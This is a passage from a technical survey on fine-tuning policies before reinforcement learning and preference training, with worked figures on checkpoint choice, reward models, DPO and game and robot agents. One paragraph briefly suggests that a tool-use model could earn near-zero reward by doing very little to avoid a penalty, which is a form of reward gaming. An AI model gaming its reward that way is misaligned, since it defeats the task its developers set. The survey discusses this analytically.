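Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest practical test of this problem in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In one set of Llama models, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

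Repeating the fine-tuning data was one cause. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving during fine-tuning through four passes over the same data, but passes beyond the second did not raise its final score. Choosing the shortest worked solutions also raised scores quickly during fine-tuning but produced worse final models.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out examples, which rises when a model has begun to memorise its training data. The other is Pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Pass@64 distinguishes a model that solves each of two problems half the time from a model that always solves one and never the other. Both average 50%, but only the first produces correct answers to reinforce on both problems.

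The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings after reinforcement learning, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Predictor | Llama, varying amount of data and passes | Mistral, same | Llama, varying choice of data | Mistral, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

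Held-out loss is not comparable between models trained on different kinds of data, because it partly reflects how closely each training set resembles the held-out examples.

Later studies agree that long fine-tuning can leave a model in a worse starting position for reinforcement learning, but they disagree about how to detect this. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the data. More passes raised its success on a single attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%. During reinforcement learning, however, the highest share of problems solved within ten attempts was 80.6% after the shortest fine-tuning and only 48.1% after the longest. Measuring the share solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) before reinforcement learning would have done little to predict this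 gap, since all the checkpoints scored between 89.7% and 93.2%.

Their reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which samples a group of rollouts for each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group teaches nothing. With eight rollouts, a success rate of p and rewards of only 0 or 1, the chance of this is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

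If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 19% when p is 18.7%, 50% when p is 8.3%, and 85% when p is 2%. The longest-trained model's success rate fell from 18.7% to 2% after 200 updates, by which point most groups were useless for training. A larger DeepSeek model, which started above 35%, did not show the reversal.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. When Aphale and Liu tested the final Qwen models with more samples per problem, the shortest-trained model solved 59.7% within ten attempts and the longest-trained solved 55.3%. The model trained for 1.9 passes did best, at 64.3%. All five models also got worse on this measure during reinforcement learning, so the training recipe may have been the problem.

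Stopping fine-tuning very early is no safer than stopping very late. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model began after 1, 8 or 16 passes of fine-tuning. Training eventually collapsed from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints, although the 16-pass checkpoint had a higher single-attempt score than the 8-pass one. *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematics for wireless signals, also reports better final accuracy from an intermediate checkpoint than from the last one.

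### Does this carry over to preferences?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and robot tasks in which a program can check for success. Kang and colleagues list other reinforcement learning methods and direct preference optimisation as open questions. There is some reason to expect the same problem with preference-based training, since people can only compare the runs they see. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which post-training also reduced the variety of language models' outputs outside reasoning tasks.

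If a wanted behaviour appears in a fraction p of runs, a random pair of runs contains exactly one with that behaviour with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 10%, about 18 of 100 comparisons show the behaviour against an alternative. At p = 1%, only about two do, and a reward model will learn poorly from so few.

The usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned policy also makes rare behaviour harder to promote. Raising a route's probability from 30% to 90% produces a KL divergence of about 0.8. Raising it from 1% to 90% produces about 3.8, so the reward has to outweigh a penalty nearly five times as large.

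Preferences also have an advantage over checkable answers because a reward model gives graded scores, so eight failed runs rarely tie exactly. The run that got closest to the goal may score highest, and reinforcement learning can then make progress from failures. This only helps if the reward model scores near misses sensibly, and it does not help an agent that never turns towards the right jumppad.

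Pass@64 requires a definition of success, which the designer of a considerate teammate may not have. The designer can instead list a few behaviours they might later prefer and count how often the agent shows each one from each starting position.

### Losses that keep alternatives open

The standard imitation loss keeps falling as the policy puts more probability on the demonstrated action, even when other actions would be just as good. On a small, carefully selected dataset, this often makes the policy overfit to the dominant patterns, as *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains.

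*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) changes the loss only at positions where the model has several plausible next tokens. Several continuations may work at the start of a reasoning step, but in the middle of a fixed phrase the next word is obvious and variety would only cause mistakes. Where the combined probability of the model's two most likely tokens is low enough, the method adds a penalty of (p − 0.5)² to the loss, where p is the probability of the demonstrated token.

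The penalty slows learning without reversing it. At p = 0.8, the ordinary loss has a slope of −1.25, and adding the penalty changes the slope to −0.65. The combined slope reaches zero only at p = 1, so training still makes the demonstrated token more likely.

One study compared four losses on eight sets of mathematics problems. GEM encourages variety everywhere, while DFT, described earlier, gives more weight to tokens to which the current model already assigns high probability.

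| Loss | Qwen 7B, before → after reinforcement learning | Llama 3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3 → 56.0 | 22.3 → 35.7 |
| GEM | 40.9 → 55.5 | 20.6 → 32.7 |
| DFT | 54.2 → 55.4 | 25.4 → 31.0 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 → 57.2 | 22.0 → 37.7 |

On both models, DFT had the highest score before reinforcement learning and the lowest afterwards. Wang and colleagues saw a similar reversal with an 8-billion-parameter model, where DFT's 13-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning became a 3-point deficit. But DFT stayed ahead on a smaller model.

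More variety does not always help later training. GEM produced more varied responses than the ordinary loss, but led to worse models after reinforcement learning. SED-SFT's gains are small and depend on its settings. With the Llama model, Chen, Liu and Meng got a score of 37.7 when they left 70% of positions out of the penalty, but about 35.7 when they left out 50% or 80%, which was no better than the ordinary loss.

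PEAR addresses a different cause, the mismatch between demonstrations from people or other models and the policy's own outputs. It corrects for this mismatch by reweighting the fine-tuning loss. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PEAR raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by up to 30 percentage points on one mathematics competition.

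A designer with a few hundred recordings probably doesn't need to start with a new loss. No published work has tested any of these language-model losses on gamepad play, and simpler remedies can deal with the most common gaps.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop fine-tuning earlier | The base policy already shows the behaviour, and later passes suppress it | The policy may still be too unreliable |
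| Add broader demonstrations | The behaviour is missing from a particular position | Someone has to find or record them |
| Raise the sampling temperature | The behaviour is present but rare | Every action becomes more random |
| Add rollouts from the base policy | People need to see more alternatives | The fine-tuned policy itself stays narrow |
| Blend weights with the base policy | Fine-tuning has already gone too far | Performance may drop before it recovers |

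Broadening the demonstrations is the most direct remedy because it adds the missing behaviour in the situation where the agent needs it. The Minecraft experiments support this, as does Kang and colleagues' finding that solutions of varied length prepared models better than short ones.

Sampling temperature changes how randomly a policy chooses, without any retraining. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three routes have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At T = 2 they become about 70%, 22% and 7%, a useful increase in variety.

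But a route in a game takes many button presses, and the temperature affects all of them. If the policy presses the wrong button on 1% of steps, a temperature of 2 raises that to about 9% when there are two options. In a 100-step run, the expected number of wrong presses rises from one to nine. A small increase in temperature is worth trying, ideally only in the first second or where routes divide. An action with zero probability will still have zero probability at any temperature.

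Rollouts from the base policy can show people alternatives that the fine-tuned policy has almost stopped producing. If 200 of 1,000 runs come from the base policy, the reward model has a better chance of learning to recognise these alternatives. The best of these runs can then serve as examples in preference fine-tuning, but they should not go straight into ordinary REINFORCE updates, which assume that the current policy produced the runs. No study here measures how much such a mixture helps, so the 20% is only a starting point. Aimless base-policy runs are best left out, because the reward model learns little about style from comparisons that they easily lose.

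Blending a policy's weights with the base model's can repair it after too much fine-tuning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for either 2 or 32 passes. After reinforcement learning, the two versions averaged 17.0 and 14.9, respectively, on a group of reasoning tests. They then took the 32-pass model, averaged its weights equally with the base model's, and reset the few neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions. This lowered its score before reinforcement learning from 10.0 to 5.4, but raised its score afterwards from 14.9 to 17.5. Averaging without the reset gave a score of 17.0 after reinforcement learning.

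That temporary drop matters more when training on preferences than when training on mathematics. People would have to compare runs from the weakened policy, and many of those runs might be too poor for the comparisons to show what the designer wants.

The evidence from agents is also weaker. For an 8-billion-parameter model that handled customer requests through tools, longer fine-tuning lowered the final score on retail tasks from 78.3% to 70.3%, and the rescue brought it back to 77.0%. On airline tasks, however, the over-trained model scored highest, at 19.9%. Keeping earlier checkpoints avoids most of these complications.

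### Choosing a checkpoint

The designer can save a checkpoint each time the number of updates roughly doubles, plus a final one, and run each checkpoint from every starting position. For each behaviour that preferences might later favour, the designer should record how often it occurs from the position where it is rarest.

The rule is then to choose the most successful checkpoint that keeps every needed behaviour above a minimum frequency. About 5% is a reasonable minimum, because roughly one random pair in ten will then show the behaviour against an alternative. Suppose the counts for Bleeding Edge looked like this:

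| Updates | Reaches any jumppad | Reaches the right jumppad from the right-hand spawn points | Held-out loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71% | 9% | 1.32 |
| 400 | 83% | 8% | 1.25 |
| 800 | 88% | 3% | 1.24 |
| 1,500 | 89% | 0.6% | 1.31 |

The best choice is the checkpoint at 400 updates. Its success rate is six points lower than the last checkpoint's, which later training can probably make up, but it takes the rare route 13 times as often (8% of runs, compared with 0.6%). With 500 runs from the two right-hand spawn points, the 8% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the difference is not due to chance.

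Held-out loss is more useful for rejecting checkpoints than for picking one. Kang and colleagues suggest ruling out any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another, then ranking the rest by success over many attempts. In the example, the checkpoint with 800 updates has the lowest loss but falls below the minimum.

When the designer cannot list the needed behaviours, Chen, Huang and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint by a tournament that needs no rewards or judges. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every other one and counts the held-out demonstrations to which the other checkpoint assigns at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score. In their graph task, this method picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than selecting by fit to the data.

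For game recordings, the tournament probably works best on short stretches of play. The probabilities of individual steps multiply, so with N = 100 and a 100-step recording, an average difference of only 0.046 in log-probability per step is enough for the whole demonstration to count as missed.

If two checkpoints are still close, a short run of reinforcement learning from each can reveal a collapse in variety. Aphale and Liu suggest checking after 150 of 400 updates whether the policy's choices have become much less varied. But a short run is a poor way to choose between the checkpoints, because the model that improves fastest at first may not perform best in the end. If every checkpoint falls below the minimum from some position, the designer should add demonstrations there and fine-tune again.

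## Collecting preferences from the fine-tuned policy

In preference training, the chosen checkpoint generates the runs to compare, initializes the reward model, and serves as the reference for later training.

### How many comparisons are informative

A comparison gives the reward model information about a behaviour only if exactly one of the two runs shows it. The table uses the formula 2p(1 − p) to calculate how many comparisons a designer would need.

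| How often the behaviour occurs | Informative pairs | Comparisons needed for 40 informative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80 |
| 30% | 42% | 95 |
| 10% | 18% | 222 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,020 |

The share of informative pairs falls again once the policy shows the behaviour in more than 50% of runs. A policy that shows it in 90% of runs also gives 18% informative pairs, but it has little left to learn.

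Fine-tuning also changes what the comparisons are about. The base policy in Bleeding Edge reached a jumppad in 56% of runs, so two random runs would both fail 19% of the time and both succeed 31% of the time. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 89% of runs, which changes those figures to 1% and 79%. Two failures give a judge little to choose between, and comparing a success with a failure mostly teaches competence, which demonstrations can teach more efficiently. Preferences about route or style come mainly from pairs of successful runs. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama model without task-specific fine-tuning produced candidates so uniformly poor that ranking them gave only noise.

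### Setting up the comparisons

Two responses to one prompt are easy to compare because both address the same request. Jelley and colleagues treat the first image of a run, plus any earlier images and actions supplied to the policy, as the equivalent of a prompt. In many games, the designer can load the same saved position twice and get different runs from the policy's random choices. In Bleeding Edge, the default sampling temperature of 1 gave enough variety.

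Sharing a starting position also stops the reward model from learning to favour one spawn point, as one of the Bleeding Edge models seems to have done. However, it makes gaps in the policy more harmful. If 30% of all runs reach the right jumppad, about 42% of pairs drawn from the whole pool are informative about it. But the fine-tuned policy almost never gets there from the right-hand spawn points, which are half the starting positions, so only about 1% of pairs starting on that side would be informative.

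Ranking several runs at once saves viewing time. A ranking of six runs implies 15 pairs, and six ten-second clips take one minute to watch, whereas 15 separate pairs would take five. A batch is also more likely to capture rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of runs, 47% of batches of six include it alongside a run without it, compared with 18% of pairs. The 15 pairs are not independent, though, because a judge who puts one run three places too high gets three pairs wrong. All the pairs from one batch should therefore go into the same set, whether training or test, because splitting them would make the test too easy.

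The time needed to collect preferences depends largely on the length of each run. Watching 100 pairs of ten-second runs takes about 33 minutes, but 100 pairs of ten-minute runs would take 33 hours. Six ten-minute runs are also hard to remember, so comparing short extracts would probably work better. Collecting runs on robots also requires resetting the scene. *SmoothVLA* (2026), a paper on robot arms, describes good human preferences over robot trajectories as expensive and slow to collect, and generates preferences automatically instead.

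### Turning comparisons into scores

The table shows how the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), changes with the gap between the two scores. The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly one update pushes the two scores apart.

| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted chance that the winner wins | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
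| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Most of the learning comes from pairs that the model predicts wrongly or with low confidence. A mistaken label continues to have a large effect on training because a good model will keep predicting the opposite label, so the pairs with the highest loss are worth rechecking.

Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of the network's features, fitting this loss is the same as logistic regression on the difference between the two runs' features, so whatever the runs have in common cancels out. If the two runs in each comparison start from the same position, the model could add five points to every run from one spawn point without changing its loss, so scores from different spawn points are not comparable. The added points would not bias REINFORCE's updates, but would make them noisier. Subtracting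 the average score for each starting position removes most of the added noise.

The model also assumes that one score per run can explain every choice. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this requires consistent rankings. If a group of judges prefers left to middle, middle to right and right to left, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. Such cycles can arise even when each judge is consistent, so a designer with one style in mind may get more consistent data from one judge than from several.

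### Starting the reward model from the policy

The layer that replaces the policy's action output in a reward model can be very small. The simplest version adds only 1,024 weights to a transformer of width 1,024, like the one in Bleeding Edge. Language-model developers often read the score at the last token, when the network has processed the whole response.

Two studies of language models tested how much the starting point matters by building reward models from successive stages of Tülu 3, which began as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They are *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The two benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

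| Starting point | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 11.3 points in one study and 3.3 in the other. The difference may be partly due to the amount of preference data. Ahrabian and colleagues used one small dataset, while Malik and colleagues combined two with about 350,000 comparisons, from which a reward model could learn much of what it would have gained from fine-tuning. A designer with a few hundred comparisons is closer to the small-data case. The later stages lowered the score in one study and raised it slightly in the other, so there is little reason to wait for them before building the first reward model.

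In the small-data study, accuracy improved mostly on difficult judgements. It rose from 53.7%, barely better than guessing, to 70.8% on hard chat comparisons, and from 64.7% to 84.9% on safety. On easy chat comparisons, the pre-trained model already scored 93.9%.

A high benchmark score did not guarantee that a reward model would train a policy well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the fine-tuned Tülu policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Among reward models from the same model family as the policy and with suitable training prompts, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Reward models built from Llama's own chat model scored higher but often failed to improve the policy. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts.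 A designer should therefore build the reward model from the policy it will train, and collect comparisons from the starting positions that reinforcement learning will use. Switching to a different base policy later may require a new reward model.

The model that a reward model is trained from matters less if the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 responses.

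Preference data from elsewhere can also help. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pre-training, in which they trained on millions of comparisons from Stack Exchange votes, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia vandalism before training on a small target dataset. With 500 target comparisons, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but not for smaller ones. With 5,000, the benefit was smaller.

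The extra stage worked better when the model learned to label each text as good or bad than when it learned to rank them. Labelling had an advantage of about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and 2 with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on rankings learns a fixed order that it then has to unlearn. Match results might be the nearest equivalent in games, but a winning player is not necessarily a considerate teammate. The Bleeding Edge network is also about a tenth of the size at which the benefit appeared in language models.

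For game agents, the main evidence is still that the Bleeding Edge reward model did better with the policy's representations than with random summaries of the images.

### The policy as a reference

Later training normally treats the fine-tuned policy as the reference and subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from it:

average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. Under the policy that maximises this objective, each run's probability is its reference probability times e^(score/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the wanted route scores 1 and every other route scores 0.

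| Reference takes the wanted route | Best policy with τ = 0.5 | Best policy with τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 98% |
| 10% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the stronger penalty, an agent that starts at 1% should not end up above 7%, however long it trains. A designer who sees such an agent stall might blame the reward model when the cause is the reference policy. Weakening the penalty helps, but it also lets the policy drift further towards behaviour that nobody has judged.

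The effect of τ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving τ. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 for their language models, but the same value would give a different penalty with a reward model whose scores are on a different scale.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same reference without training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

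score = τ × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant for the starting position

The constant cancels when both runs share a starting position. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

L = −log σ(τ × [log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))])

At the first update the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the loss starts at any other value, the program has probably loaded the wrong reference or computed the two sets of probabilities differently.

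DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the steps in a run. In a 100-step run with τ = 0.1, an average change of 0.2 per step in favour of the winner gives a difference of 2 after multiplying by τ, enough to predict the preference with 88% confidence. DPO can therefore fit a comparison by slightly shifting the probability of every action, including actions that had nothing to do with the judge's choice.

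Good fine-tuning seems to matter for DPO as well. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO on a fixed dataset often did no better than supervised fine-tuning of a large model and needed a fine-tuned starting point to work well. ORPO, another preference method, seemed to depend less on that starting point.

### Judging moments within one run

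Sometimes the designer cannot arrange two similar runs. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had this problem in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where one player gives instructions or asks questions and another responds. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), the team first trained an agent to imitate recordings of two people playing these roles. After about 700,000 updates, this training no longer improved the agent's performance on a test of placing one object next to another.

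The researchers asked people to mark moments within a single episode when the agent made progress or a mistake, rather than choose the better of two episodes. Each episode lasted five minutes and had its own room, conversation and tasks, so comparing two made little sense. Starting both from the same position would not have helped much, because long conversations soon diverge. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, raters marked picking up the roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. The researchers collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or roughly 30,000 hours of recordings. That is about 14 marks per episode, and most episodes had only one rater.

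These marks can still serve as comparisons. The later of two moments counts as better if only positive marks lie between them, and the earlier one does if only negative marks lie between them. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, skipping pairs with both kinds of mark in between. Where there were no marks, they penalised changes in the score. They also created artificial mistakes in a third of the episodes by swapping in the wrong instruction or reply.

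The agent's reward at each step was the change in score since the previous step. Apart from discounting, these changes add up over an episode to the final score minus the first, so an agent that kept picking up and dropping the same object should gain little.

Both the reward model and the new agent started from the imitation agent. To train the new agent, the program recreated recorded episodes and replayed the human's instructions while the agent acted freely. Because the instructions were recorded, the human could not answer clarifying questions, which made conversation harder to learn. The agent also trained on human demonstrations throughout. The researchers needed a KL penalty only for the choice of when to speak, with a weight of 0.001.

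Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate on the placement test. In live sessions with people, the agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was about 92% of the human rate. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters, so making the imitator larger did not replace feedback. Agents trained on scripted rewards did well on the scripted tests but badly with people, whose requests were far more varied.

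A second round of feedback also helped. For tower building, Abramson and colleagues collected 55,000 episodes from the imitation agent and trained a new agent, then collected 66,000 more from that agent and trained another. The second new agent did better than the first and scored above people on the task. The new feedback helped because, as they explain, a reward model is accurate only for behaviour close to what people have seen.

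The study's gains were larger for movement than for speech. It does not show how much feedback was necessary, and few designers could collect even a hundredth of the amount it used. Marking individual moments can also make an agent short-sighted. If raters usually mark putting down an object as a mistake, the agent may avoid doing so even when it needs free hands to finish the task.

### Preferring recordings to rollouts

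A designer with almost no time for judging can always count recordings of the wanted style as preferred over the agent's own play. ALIGN-GAP, the method in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), does this by pairing short stretches of play from ten recorded episodes with stretches of the agent's play. The reward model then learns what distinguishes the style from the agent's habits.

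The agents in this study had learned from game rewards rather than demonstrations. Switching them directly to the new reward model often destroyed their skills. In one running simulation, the player to be imitated earned a return of 105, while an agent trained directly on the reward model fell to about zero. Imitating the ten episodes from scratch did just as badly. With ALIGN-GAP, the agent finished within one point of the target.

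The method makes two changes to the reward. It subtracts the score that the original agent's actions would have received in the same situations, so habits the agent already shares with the recordings earn almost nothing. It also blends the old and new rewards:

(1 − α) × game reward + α × corrected preference score

with α rising from 0 to 1 during training. Removing this gradual switch usually hurt more than removing the correction. ALIGN-GAP beat the other methods on 17 of 21 tasks.

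The "humans" in the running tasks were agents trained with different weights on speed, health and effort, so their style was more consistent than a person's would be. With recordings of real people, the reward model might also learn to detect irrelevant differences, such as another player's graphics settings. An agent fine-tuned on demonstrations may have no game reward to combine with the new reward. It could instead keep training on the demonstrations, as the Playhouse agent did, to keep its skills while it learns from the new reward.

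### Preference training for robots

Robot developers have recently begun to add preference training after fine-tuning on demonstrations. *STARE-VLA* (2025) applies this approach to two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. It fine-tunes the models on demonstrations, pairs successful runs with failed ones, and trains on the pairs with a DPO-style loss, using the frozen fine-tuned model as the reference. One version gives more weight to the stages of a task where the two runs differ most, which reduces DPO's tendency to change actions that didn't affect the result.

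Pairs are harder to collect on a real robot because a person can't put a spilled cup back exactly as it was to try another action. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid pairs in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 300 demonstrations of simulated tasks, and it succeeded only 44% to 46% of the time on three of the tasks. A person then watched the robot and took over when it got into trouble. The program labelled the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and the person's corrections as desirable.

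The training score for an action is again log(policy probability / reference probability). The loss raises this score for desirable actions and lowers it for undesirable ones, relative to the KL divergence between the two policies. After each round of takeovers, the current policy becomes the new reference, so the robot can move further from its original demonstrations over several rounds without a large jump in any single round.

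Xia and colleagues also had to correct for the policy's encoding of movements as numbered buckets, because the ordinary loss treats small and large errors as equally wrong. They gave more weight to desirable actions that the policy predicted badly and to undesirable actions that it still came close to repeating. Half of each training batch came from expert actions, a quarter from corrections and a quarter from failures, because corrections were rare and would otherwise have had little influence. They report steadier improvement than with DAgger or other preference methods.

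This approach would suit a game designer who already takes over when the agent gets stuck. Ordinary imitation has to discard the agent's mistakes, but this approach uses them as examples of what to avoid. At ten actions per second, the ten-step rule would count only the agent's actions in the last second before the takeover as mistakes. That may be too short if the agent took a wrong turn five seconds earlier, so the designer should check a few recordings before choosing the window length.

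## Deciding whether to skip, shorten or repeat the stage

A designer who plans to collect preferences anyway may wonder whether demonstrations are worth adding. The designer can train on demonstrations alone, on preferences or another reward alone, on one after the other, or on both throughout.

*Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) makes a distinction that helps with this choice, between the difficulties of exploration and specification. Exploration means experiencing the right outcomes, which is hard when there are many. An agent that makes 20 left-or-right choices in a row, for example, can reach about a million outcomes. Specification means knowing whether an outcome was good. Demonstrations mainly help with exploration and preferences with specification, so the value of the stage depends largely on how much the base policy can already do.

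### Demonstrations and preferences in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared three of the four options on nine games. The agents had no broad pre-training, could not see the game's score, and learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program that knew the score made the comparisons instead of a person.

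The agent that used both kinds of feedback first imitated an expert player, then trained on a reward model. It kept the demonstrations in its training data to the end, so the study does not test using one kind of feedback strictly after the other.

| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations to preferences |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Large gain; preferences alone led to no progress |
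| Hero | Large gain; without demonstrations, more comparisons did not help |
| Q*bert | Large gain; 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations beat 6,800 without |
| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | No significant difference |
| Seaquest | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | Harmful, probably because the expert played relatively poorly |

Adding preferences to demonstrations helped more consistently. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where adding preferences made the agent much worse unless the researchers also used the demonstrations as examples of preferred play.

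Training on a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and training on half worked about as well as training on the full set. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

Preferences were a poor way to guide an agent's exploration. When human contractors compared clips, they tended to favour those in which the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction. This trapped some agents in repetitive, useless behaviour.

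These agents were trained from scratch, so the results probably overstate how much a well pre-trained policy needs demonstrations. But they fit the right jumppad case in Bleeding Edge well, since the agent there also needed to find a route before preferences could improve it.

### When reinforcement learning fails without the stage

Language models start with far more knowledge than the Atari agents, but reinforcement learning can still fail if they lack a basic skill. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on four tasks, two of which required tools. Without prior fine-tuning, the model made frequent format errors during reinforcement learning on the search task, and more and more of its answers exceeded the length limit. The paper's standard procedure therefore began with fine-tuning on successful examples, which taught the model how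 to call a tool and read the result.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, saw a more complete failure. They wanted agents to use administrator tools only after trying tools with limited permissions. With reinforcement learning alone, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's reward quickly fell to almost zero and stayed there. When they first fine-tuned the model on 1,994 examples of tool use, its reward rose steadily during reinforcement learning and came close to its maximum.

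They suggest that the untrained model could not reliably form valid tool calls. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and their reward function allows another explanation. A run earned 1 for finishing the task with ordinary tools, −1 for using an administrator tool too early, and 0.1 for most other failures, before small adjustments. A model that learned to avoid the penalty by doing very little would also earn close to zero. Counting valid calls during training would show which explanation is right.

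The evidence from process diagrams is more mixed. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* compares models that turn written descriptions into business process diagrams, with and without fine-tuning on 1,552 examples before reinforcement learning. The table shows how well the valid diagrams followed the notation's rules, with the number of valid diagrams out of 105 in brackets.

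| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned first | Llama, reinforcement learning only | Qwen 2.5 14B, fine-tuned first | Qwen, reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) | 0.888 (101) | 0.875 (94) |
| Equal weights, separate implementation | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) | 0.876 (101) | 0.895 (87) |
| Extra weight on meaning | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) | 0.816 (92) | 0.928 (96) |

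With equal weights, fine-tuning first raised Llama's syntactic score by 0.262. It did not significantly change Qwen's syntactic score, and it lowered Qwen's score for matching the description's meaning by 0.032. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* suggests that Qwen already handled the output format well, so the examples mostly narrowed the range of outputs it tried.

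The large gap for Llama is less reliable than it looks. The top two rows use mathematically identical rewards, yet the gap in syntax shrinks from 0.262 to 0.03. Fine-tuning still produced far more valid diagrams, but when the reward gave extra weight to meaning, Llama did better without fine-tuning. Each configuration was trained only once, so chance may explain part of these differences. Both models had also already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment tests only whether to skip fine-tuning for one task.

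### When a designer can skip it

The best-known example of skipping the stage is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The researchers who studied process diagrams credit DeepSeek's work with showing that checkable rewards can produce sophisticated reasoning without demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues had similar success on the two ACLArena tasks that did not need tools. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model raised its score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition from 6.5% to 25.8%, and a separate run raised its instruction-following score from 46.0% to 86.2%. They skipped fine-tuning for these tasks because the base model already had basic reasoning ability, although the same model needed fine-tuning for other tasks.

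Skipping the stage does not prevent forgetting, however. The model trained only to follow instructions went from 6.5% to zero on the mathematics competition.

There is less evidence for skipping the stage with game agents. Reinforcement learning from the Bleeding Edge base policy covered the left and right jumppads more evenly, but ended up performing worse than the fine-tuned policy.

**One-step preference training.** Some methods combine imitation and preference training. *ORPO* (2024) keeps the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response and adds a term that compares the odds of the two responses:

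L = −log π(winner) − λ × log σ(log[odds(winner) / odds(loser)])

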